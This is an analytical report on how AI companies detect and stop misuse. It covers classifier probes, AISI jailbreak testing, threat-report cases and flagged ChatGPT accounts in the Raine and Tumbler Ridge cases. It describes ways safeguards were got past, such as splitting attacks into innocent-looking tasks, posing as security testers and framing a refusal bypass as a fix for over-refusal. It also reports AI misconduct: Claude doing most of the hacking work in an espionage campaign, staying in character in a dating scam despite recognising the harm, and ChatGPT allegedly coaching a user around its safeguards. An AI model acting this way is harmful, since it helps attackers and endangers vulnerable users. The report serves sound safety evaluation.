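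The preferred probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short coding requests, or 70,000 in 10 million, even though the researchers set its threshold by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. It also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns and 42% of those that another model had rewritten to avoid detection. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model used as a classifier for comparison, missed 14% and 21%, respectively. The researchers say their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the filter.

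Google's two-stage system sends only about 8% of requests to a language model, and the probe can block the clearest cases by itself. In Anthropic's design, the probe can only escalate requests to the classifier, which always evaluates a request before any refusal.

In OpenAI's biology monitors, as Cunningham and colleagues describe them, a fast first model checks only whether content concerns biology, and a second model that uses more compute assesses whatever the first one flags. Recognising a topic is easier than recognising an attack, so the first model can be simple. But every biology student's question also goes to the second model, and a request disguised so that it doesn't look like biology may never reach it.

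### Passing requests to a weaker model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a different way to handle false alarms. When a classifier flags a request about biology or hacking, the system sends it to a less capable model and notifies the customer. That model was Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and by August Opus 5 had replaced it for biology requests. Customers with innocent questions therefore usually still get a decent answer, which makes a high false positive rate easier to tolerate.

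*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose, so that a dangerous request has to look very innocent to get through. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk work, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw), even though security professionals write exploits every day. They also block much of a third, low-risk group, which includes searches for flaws that other tools can already find. The fourth group, ordinary defensive work such as debugging, should pass, and any block there is a false alarm.

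Fable 5 launched with an even wider margin for biology, with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the classifier's constitution with comments from outside experts and retrained the classifier. Biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Questions about lab results or symptoms now mostly get through, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not. The change is an improvement only if the new classifier still catches as much harmful content as the old one. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful content, but gives no supporting evidence.

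Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5, with fewer safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development, while Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers kept passing the tasks to Opus 4.8. This large difference is the closest thing to a controlled experiment on a filter's effect. But capability tests presumably contain few disguised requests, so the result is better evidence about open requests than about disguised ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the September update as again a single model in two versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

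Classifiers protect only the model versions deployed with them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the Claude models that broke into real systems during tests that summer were deliberately run without cyber safeguards, so those break-ins are not evidence of how well the classifiers work.

### Tests by outsiders

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) compared five specialised filters on the market with general language models that were simply asked whether a request was harmful. The general models did better. GPT-4 caught about 87% of both plain and disguised harmful requests and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. NVIDIA's NeMo, the best of the specialised filters, flagged 19% of harmless ones. Another filter, LLM Guard, missed nearly every plainly worded harmful request, apparently because it detected the style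 of known jailbreaks rather than harmful content.

These systems dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers had no access to the filters that large AI companies use internally. Their results still support building filters from capable language models, as Anthropic does. They also found that models often answer requests they themselves classify as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so up to 30% of the time, and Mistral Large more than half the time. Recognising a dangerous request is evidently not enough to make a model refuse it, which is a good argument for a separate check.

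The most informative attacks come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose staff pose as attackers to test companies' safeguards, with the companies' cooperation. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so it measures how long an expert needs to find one. For biological misuse, this took 10 minutes on one leading system and more than 7 hours on another released six months later. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of safeguards, including real-time monitors such as Anthropic's.

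Protection is uneven, though. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by AISI researcher Davies, reports that breaking the safeguards took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't noticeably harder to break. In an attack competition, general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness across models. AISI concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences.

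Results from 2026 are less encouraging than the jump from 10 minutes to 7 hours. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Decoder reports that AISI later took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request it tried against OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. According to a summary of OpenAI's July documentation for GPT-5.6 by Penligent, a security company, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. AISI's testers had unusually extensive access, including some knowledge of how the safeguards worked, so an ordinary criminal would probably need longer.

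A classifier that takes an expert six or seven hours to bypass would stop most amateurs but very few governments. Attackers also have more to gain from bypassing classifiers as models become more capable. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the company's "critical" threshold for cyber capability after the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

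People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with other companies that rates the severity of jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find.

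### What a blocked request proves

Even a correct block may have prevented nothing, because the attack might have failed anyway. Sharma and colleagues measured this by running a sample of their red team's prompts against four set-ups. Out of every 1,000 prompts, roughly:

- 160 got a harmful answer from a model with no safeguards at all;
- 140 got one from a model with trained refusal;
- 20 got one after the researchers added an input filter;
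- 5 got one with both input and output filters.

About 840 of the 1,000 attacks failed even without any defence, probably because the red-teamers had changed their questions so much to get past the filters that the answers were no longer useful. The filters made the difference in 135 cases, so a company that credited its filters with all 995 failed attacks would be exaggerating about sevenfold. The input filter seems to account for most of the 135, but that is partly because the researchers added it first. The output filter might have stopped many of the same prompts.

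The 86% and 4.4% from the automated tests largely avoid this problem, because the researchers discarded any prompt that failed against an unprotected model. This is also why trained refusal let through 14% of the attacks in one test and 86% in the other.

An attack can also succeed without giving the attacker anything new. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government imposed export controls on it because Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. For one flaw, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit it. Anthropic had to suspend the model for everyone until July 1. When Anthropic tested other models, all of them could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the report down, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. It then trained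 a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding work more often.

Biology may be different, because Anthropic found in its assessments that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities they could not find elsewhere. If that's right, a correct block in biology matters far more than one on a routine software flaw, and it makes little sense to add the two together.

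The number of blocks also depends on how persistent people are. Participants in Anthropic's public contest held more than 300,000 chats, nearly 900 each, so one determined person can produce hundreds of blocks and still succeed. Counting people or campaigns is therefore better than counting requests. Some people who get past the classifiers will be found only when investigators examine their accounts later.

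A filter that misses some dangerous requests can still be useful. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, making a weapon takes many steps, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. With ten steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard. It also ignores that attackers can try again or fill the gaps from a textbook, so the real protection is surely weaker.

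### Probes in the narrow and wide counts

The red-team blocks are simple to record under most of the headings. They happened in testing, a filter gave the first signal and stopped the reply, nobody explained anything about the model, and no harm occurred. The refusal rates from real traffic can't be counted as catches because they don't separate dangerous requests from false alarms.

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers examine text, so they are filters in both counts. So are OpenAI's biology monitors, as far as their published description goes. Anthropic's 2026 system can refuse only after the probe has escalated the exchange, so every block moves from filters to model understanding in the wide count. The 0.55 in the formula doesn't necessarily mean 55% of the credit, because the raw scores of the probe and the classifier may be on different scales. In Google's system, blocks that the probe makes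 alone move to model understanding in the wide count, and those that the language model decides remain with filters. Anthropic describes Fable's classifiers only as smaller automated AI systems, so they are "unknown" in the wide count.

The best-documented filter of 2026 therefore counts as either an output filter or understanding of the model, depending on the definition. The last two rows of Cunningham and colleagues' results suggest that adding the probe cut the computing required to an eighth. The red team found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with about two expected at the rate for the system without a probe, and that difference is too small to be meaningful. Research on model internals greatly reduced the computing this filter needs, and perhaps made it somewhat stronger, but did not explain why the model would have answered.

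## Misuse found later by investigators

Classifiers assess one exchange or conversation at a time, but a hacking campaign can involve thousands of requests that each look like routine technical work. AI companies therefore employ investigators who search stored logs and account records and follow up tips from outsiders. All the cases in this section come from customer use, although many of the users had stolen somebody else's access or bought it from an unauthorised reseller.

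The companies' own threat reports supply nearly all the public evidence. The most detailed are Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Many case studies include internet addresses and other traces that outsiders can check, so they are better evidence than a bare statement. But Anthropic chose the cases, and it describes the latest set as its most notable, not as typical misuse. Most bans never get a write-up. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), another Anthropic study analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026.

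### How an investigation runs

The investigation with the clearest public record began in May 2026, when Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to find mutations that enhance chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, and to select the most virulent versions in live animals. When Anthropic reviewed the request, it noticed that the researchers appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic opened an investigation even though the classifier had blocked every exchange.

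The investigators then linked accounts and found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform sent its traffic through US servers and used a service that kept no record of the content. But its developers also used Claude to build the platform, and they did this outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts. This is presumably how Anthropic learned so much about them.

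A filter gave the first signal and stopped the original request. Anthropic then banned all the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and shared its findings with other AI companies and governments, but the operator was back within days. The developers later changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. They got Claude to write much of the code for this by describing the task as fixing excessive refusals.

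In other cases, users exposed themselves through small mistakes. About 70 supposedly independent news sites shared one hosting deployment, which led investigators to a single Claude account. Iranian propagandists hid their location with virtual private networks (VPNs) and foreign phone numbers but named their employers and job titles in conversation with Claude. Reading the conversations is often the only way to establish intent. One Russian procurement manager's requests for quotes and supplier searches looked routine on their own, but his briefings to his director described them as a way to get around European trade controls.

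After a ban, Anthropic usually turns what it has learned into new automated checks. It began developing a tailored classifier after a data-extortion case in 2025, and has since launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. If one of these blocks a similar request next year, a simple tally of catches would list only the filter, even though the filter exists partly because people investigated an earlier case.

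Warnings to victims matter most when an attacker has already broken in, because banning the attacker's account doesn't stop them from using a stolen password. Anthropic wrote that it notified organisations affected by the 2025 espionage campaign "as appropriate", so it is unclear how many it told.

### What gave the first signal

The September 2026 report covers 44 identifiable cases. Sorted by what Anthropic says about how it found them, they look like this:

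| Stated first signal | Cases | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier block | 1 | The chikungunya application |
| Outside tip | 2 | A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic; fake grassroots posts in Kenya |
| "Internal detections" | 2 | An election-manipulation platform in Malaysia; Russian state-media staff |
| Internal or "ongoing" investigations | 9 | Five influence operations; four weapons cases |
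| Not disclosed | 30 | All 6 cyber, 10 surveillance and 7 distillation cases; 4 in biology, 2 in weapons, 1 dating scam |

(Distillation here means covertly harvesting a model's answers to train a competing model.)

Only the first two rows clearly identify the first signal. An "internal detection" could be a classifier, an account-risk score or something else, and something must have prompted an "internal investigation". Anthropic gives one more clue, which is that the 70 news sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other on September 11, 2025. It's unclear whether anyone noticed this that day or only later.

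Anthropic disclosed more in August 2025. Of ten cases, it found two through "ad hoc threat hunting", in which staff presumably went looking without an alert. An outside researcher pointed out a third, a romance-scam bot, and public reporting revealed a fourth, in which North Koreans used Claude to hold down remote jobs. An automated account check caught one case, and Clio, a tool that analyses users' conversations while protecting their privacy, caught another. Anthropic did not say what first alerted it to the other four. The two found by threat hunting were among the most serious, which suggests that the automated checks of the time were missing some of the worst cases.

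Anthropic does not credit interpretability with the first signal in any of the three reports. Clio analyzes conversations rather than activations. The biology classifier may have included an activation probe, since Anthropic had described such a system by then. The chikungunya case is therefore classified as a filter catch in the narrow count and as "unknown" in the wide one. Interpretability could in principle have provided the first signal in some of the 30 undisclosed cases, but Anthropic funds interpretability research and would have good reason to mention a success.

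No chain-of-thought monitor is reported to have given the first sign of misuse either, but one case suggests that such monitors could have helped. A China-based studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles. Claude talked to at least 25,000 people through these profiles during two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play product. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character anyway, including when users disclosed serious illness or distress.

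### How much damage came first

The table gives the main cases. GTG, for "Generative Threat Group", is Anthropic's label for people it has observed abusing AI.

| Case | First signal | How long it ran | Harm before it stopped | Stopping layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, data extortion, 2025 | Threat hunting | At least a month | Up to 17 or more organisations affected; ransom demands sometimes above $500,000 | Account bans |
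| Chinese campaign against Vietnam, 2025 | Threat hunting | Nine months | Telecoms firms and government databases apparently breached | Not stated |
| GTG-1002, Chinese espionage, 2025 | Sustained attack activity | Not stated | A handful of about 30 targets breached | Bans over ten days |
| GTG-20006, Russian-linked espionage, 2026 | Not disclosed | Not stated | Email taken from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records stolen | "Disrupted"; probably bans |
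| GTG-50014, ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 | Not disclosed | About three weeks on one stolen key | Over a terabyte taken from one company alone | Account bans; fate of the key not stated |
| GTG-50029, hacktivist, 2026 | Not disclosed | A month on stolen keys | Internal access to at least 14 organisations | "Disrupted"; probably bans |

The espionage campaign of September 2025 shows why misuse is hard to catch in real time. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at times handling several requests a second. Anthropic writes that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but does not say whether a program or a person noticed it, or how long the attacks had been running.

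Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. By then the group had stolen data and had apparently handed its access to some networks to other teams. Banning the accounts could not undo either. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work, which slowed the attackers somewhat because they had to check its results.

GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to the Russian state hacking group Midnight Blizzard, was harder for victims' defences to stop. It used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, to rebuild the malware until they no longer did. The group planned or attempted attacks on more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and reached some people by tampering with hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic doesn't say what first alerted it to the group, when the activity began or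 whether it banned the accounts. In its weapons cases, it defines disruption as banning every account it could link to an actor, and it probably means the same here.

Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI access keys from the companies they broke into. A key is a secret code that lets a company's software use an AI model, with the use billed to the company. The thieves used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Stolen keys let them use the model without paying and made their traffic look like the owner's. Anthropic does not disclose who noticed the theft, or whether it or the owner cancelled the key.

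These attackers were also fast. In one breach of a software company, they went from first access to bulk theft in only hours, and in another they went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Even a daily review of logs would come too late for victims like these, so investigations of hacking mainly protect later victims.

Influence operations give investigators more time, because a fake news site needs an audience before it can do much damage. The network of 70 sites published at least 8,913 articles, but most attracted little response from real people. Investigation prevents less harm when the operator already has an audience. The Central African radio operation broadcast daily and appeared in local news outlets before Anthropic found it through a tip from a group that tracks Russian influence.

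A ban is least useful once Claude has helped to build something that works without it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system covering roughly 25 million SIM cards, and the state intelligence service now runs the system on its own computers with another model. A weapons group in Yemen had built offline simulation tools before it was banned. It had also test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to work out what had gone wrong.

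### The other biology cases

Anthropic describes four biology cases besides chikungunya, and does not disclose the first signal in any of them.

In the first case, a researcher used Claude over several weeks and thousands of messages to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on stronger models block such work, so all the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical. The classifiers limited the harm but did not end the activity, so the case does not fit well in a record that lists only catches and misses.

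In another case Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifier let it through because the researchers proposed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, and its logins came through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used.

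The last two researchers were designing toxins and venom molecules, largely for medical purposes. The biology classifier let most of this through by design, since it covers known weapons of potentially catastrophic impact. Anthropic stopped this work in May 2026 by banning the accounts for evading its regional restrictions.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, so whether there was harm to prevent must stay "unknown". The New York Times headline, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, fits the chikungunya application much better than the other cases. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, was more alarmed, calling them "chilling examples". Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't reliably distinguish a vaccine researcher from a weapons researcher, and that the company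 needs to know who the user is and keep some record of what they do.

### Cases from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's published cases from 2026 tend to involve scams and influence operations. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), includes two scam operations and four covert influence operations. OpenAI later described a scam network in Cambodia that ran romance, investment and gambling frauds. IT之家's news report *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (2026) attributes the first lead to WhatsApp. OpenAI banned the accounts and, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, blocked new registrations. The total losses are unknown, but some scammers said in their chats that victims had lost thousands of dollars.

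OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another case, in which an investigation into AI-generated social media posts led the company to a fake think tank with copied academic work and an index that praised Russia. The campaign seems to have reached few people. OpenAI again stopped the activity by banning accounts, as it did with two likely Chinese clusters described in its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. One of those clusters blamed AI data centres for higher electricity bills.

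A Russian operation that OpenAI disclosed on October 8, 2026 had gone much further. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covers it and an Iranian operation. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the Russians ran a research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5 on a scale of how far a campaign has spread, the first it had disrupted at that level. The Iranians had placed almost 100 articles under false names. Most of the Russian activity that OpenAI saw consisted of operators writing reports to a superior, not propaganda. A filter for propaganda would have found little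 to block, but the reports were very useful to investigators.

Google and Microsoft can observe attacks from the victims' side. In July 2026 Microsoft published an analysis of the hotel Wi-Fi technique that GTG-20006 used, under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic cites the analysis but does not say whether Microsoft's work helped it find the group. Google's contribution is clearer in an October 2024 case. North Korean hackers opened four Claude accounts using internet addresses and domains, some of which Google and the security firm Silent Push had already reported. Anthropic's automated checks banned two of the accounts immediately, and the hackers abandoned the other two without sending any prompts.

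AI companies also share tips with each other. The Kenyan case started when OpenAI warned about people who had returned to its platform after earlier enforcement. If a company doesn't share its findings, the misuse may just move to a competitor.

### Bans, identity checks and usage limits

Account bans stopped the misuse in most of these cases. Their large advantage over filters is that investigators don't have to recognise every harmful request. Once investigators know who is behind an account, they can block all of that person's work, including the parts that look innocent. A mistaken ban also blocks all of a legitimate customer's work, and none of Anthropic's three reports includes the number of bans the company later reversed.

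The weakness of banning accounts is that people come back. A man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using for distillation, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind such accounts so that it can act against all of them together. Some people also use several companies' models at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that had returned after earlier action and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. The North Korean hackers whose accounts Anthropic banned before their first prompt went on to compromise more than 140 victims, according to outside researchers.

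With identity checks, opening a new account takes more than a new email address. Anthropic can require them when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. The checks do little against a stolen key, because the key belongs to a genuine customer. A reseller can also pass the check once and then serve dozens of strangers. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group, exploited real people's identity checks by sending victims to a copy of a verification page that passed their details to the real one, then taking over the verified session.

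Usage limits have the weakest record. Anthropic does not credit them with stopping any of the cases, and large operators can stay under them by spreading requests across many accounts. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than six requests per account per day, far fewer than an office worker might send. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 each, which might look high for a person but not for a coding agent. Limits can still restrain someone with a single account, but threat reports are unlikely to include such cases.

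### Why no hacking turned up on Fable or Mythos

Anthropic reports that the hackers in its September 2026 cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. It attributes this to the safeguards on those two models. Some direct evidence supports this explanation. Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to extract Fable's hacking skills to train its own model but gave up after the safeguards degraded its results. Its employees then switched to Opus 4.6 and a competitor's leading model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

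So the safeguards worked, and the attackers went elsewhere. That may not matter to Anthropic's customers, but for everyone else the benefit of the safeguards depends on how much less capable the alternatives are. GTG-20006 and the ShinyHunters affiliates did a lot of damage without Fable.

Limited access is also a large part of the explanation. Mythos was never open to the general public. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026. Given Fable 5's June launch and its suspension until July 1, customers could use it for only about 65 of those 274 days. Suppose the six cyber cases had each fallen on a random day, and the hackers had always chosen Fable when it was available. The chance of seeing none on Fable would still be

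$$\left(1 - \frac{65}{274}\right)^6 \approx 0.20$$

This is crude, because campaigns last for weeks and the hacktivist was active in spring, before Fable existed. But even if the safeguards were completely ineffective, an empty record would not be surprising.

Anthropic's wording could mean that it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable at all, or only that it found none in the cases it published. The first would be much stronger evidence. The 832 banned accounts amount to about 16 a week, or roughly 150 over the time that Fable was available. If none of a similar number of bans involved Fable, chance would be a poor explanation.

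Both readings also depend on how well the investigators can find misuse. The campaign against Vietnam lasted nine months, so a careful hacker who started using Fable in July could easily have still been undetected at the end of August. Anthropic also does not say whether it would count misuse under Fable or Opus when Fable's classifiers had passed the request to Opus. It has not included figures for blocked attempts and banned accounts per million requests on each model, which would answer much of this.

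## Warnings that were raised and not acted on

Investigators who find misuse usually stop it by banning accounts, at least for a while. But a flag has no effect until a program or a person responds to it. In the two ChatGPT cases below, software detected signs of danger, but the response failed to prevent a death. Both cases involve customer use, though warnings can also be dismissed inside a company, as OpenAI did with a security alert in June 2026. Both cases are in court, so some of the evidence consists of allegations that OpenAI disputes.

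### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his distress. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August.

The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the parents' lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It says the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that ChatGPT's memory feature had stored his age. The parents say OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT cut off requests for copyrighted text. They also allege that ChatGPT gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt.

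Those 377 flags may not have been visible to anyone at the time. Fortune (2025) reported the number the day after the parents sued, before OpenAI would normally have handed over internal records. The parents' lawyers may have produced the flags themselves by running his messages through the moderation tool that OpenAI offers to software developers. If so, the number comes from a replay test, and the live system may have flagged more or fewer messages.

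Even OpenAI's defence implies that ChatGPT detected signs of danger. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court ChatGPT had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and that his death was "not caused by ChatGPT". According to The Decoder, its lawyers argue that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. OpenAI accuses the family of quoting selectively, but it filed the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check. The two sides mostly disagree about whether the suggestions to seek help were an adequate response and whether the rest of what ChatGPT wrote made things worse.

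OpenAI has admitted two general weaknesses, though not that either caused Raine's death. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published the day his parents sued, the company wrote that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through content it should have blocked. It also wrote that safety training can weaken over a long conversation, so ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but give a harmful answer many messages later. The complaint cites OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o, the model Raine used. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% on single questions and 73.5% in longer conversations.

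### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenarios involving gun violence. Human reviewers examined the account. About a dozen employees debated whether to act, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by The Standard (Hong Kong). Mother Jones (2026) reports that company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold for telling the police, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

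On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed two family members at home and six people at the local secondary school before killing herself. Another 27 people were injured.

OpenAI admits most of this. In a letter to Canada's AI minister two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, confirmed the flag, the human review, the ban and the decision not to go to the police. DW reports that Sam Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry", and that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) describes the province's allegation, still unproven, that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The allegation relies on the accounts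 of whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

O'Leary's letter also revealed that Van Rootselaar had opened another account after the ban. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public.

OpenAI may have had a third chance to refer the account to police. O'Leary wrote that the company had revised its rules for police referrals "several months ago", with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. A user no longer had to mention a target, a means and a time before staff could treat a threat as imminent. She wrote that, under the current rules, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June. If those rules were in place well before February, reviewing old bans could have led to a referral before the attack. She did not mention such a review in the letter.

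The lawsuits have since revealed more about ChatGPT's replies. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises two Mother Jones articles from that autumn, which report that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar on getting round its safeguards and praised an ammunition device she had made. OpenAI replies that the plaintiffs have quoted selectively. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, ChatGPT refused her requests over 1,800 times and suggested more than 500 times that she get professional help. The refusals may be a good defence of the model, but they make the company harder to defend, because even a crude count of refusals per account would have singled out a user like this. If many of the refusals came after June, that count could have led staff to the second account.

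By September 2026, 37 victims and relatives had sued OpenAI, according to The New York Times (2026), and the province sued later that month. Proctor (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* that OpenAI has argued that the cases belong in British Columbia. The company also argues that it does not share a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient threatens an identifiable person. On December 3, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the chat logs sealed in their entirety, but she did not rule on whether OpenAI was liable.

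OpenAI also denies a duty to warn in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It adds that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's own staff had discussed calling the police in that case.

### When to review, interrupt or tell someone

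Acting on these flags was harder than it looks in hindsight, because OpenAI has a great many others. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over a million people every week (TechBriefly, 2025). Hundreds of thousands more showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to measure accurately.

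If a human reviewer spent ten minutes on each of 1.2 million people a week, the work would take 200,000 hours, or about 5,000 full-time staff. A detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would correctly flag about 1.08 million of those people and wrongly flag about 800,000 others. More than half the flags would be right, a far higher share than for biological weapons. But a correct flag means only that someone talked about suicide in a worrying way, and most people who do that will not attempt it.

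A company therefore has to choose whom to review first, and the number of flags on each account is an obvious basis. An account with 20 flags in a week, as Raine's allegedly had, must be much rarer than an account with one. Reviewing whole accounts rather than single messages also helps when the latest message looks harmless. The complaint alleges that the last photograph Raine sent, after months of conversations about suicide, scored 0% for self-harm risk.

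**Interrupting the conversation.** The Raines allege that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". They regard this as a way to keep people using the product. There is also a reasonable case for staying in the conversation, because someone in distress may have nobody else to talk to at that moment, and a refusal may send them to a chatbot with weaker safeguards. According to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar wrote that she disliked the newer version's cautious replies and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

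But a model can keep talking without giving dangerous information, and most of OpenAI's changes aim for this. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI said it was beginning to send conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said follow safety guidelines more consistently. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) claims that a later update cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. OpenAI has also introduced "safety summaries", meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time.

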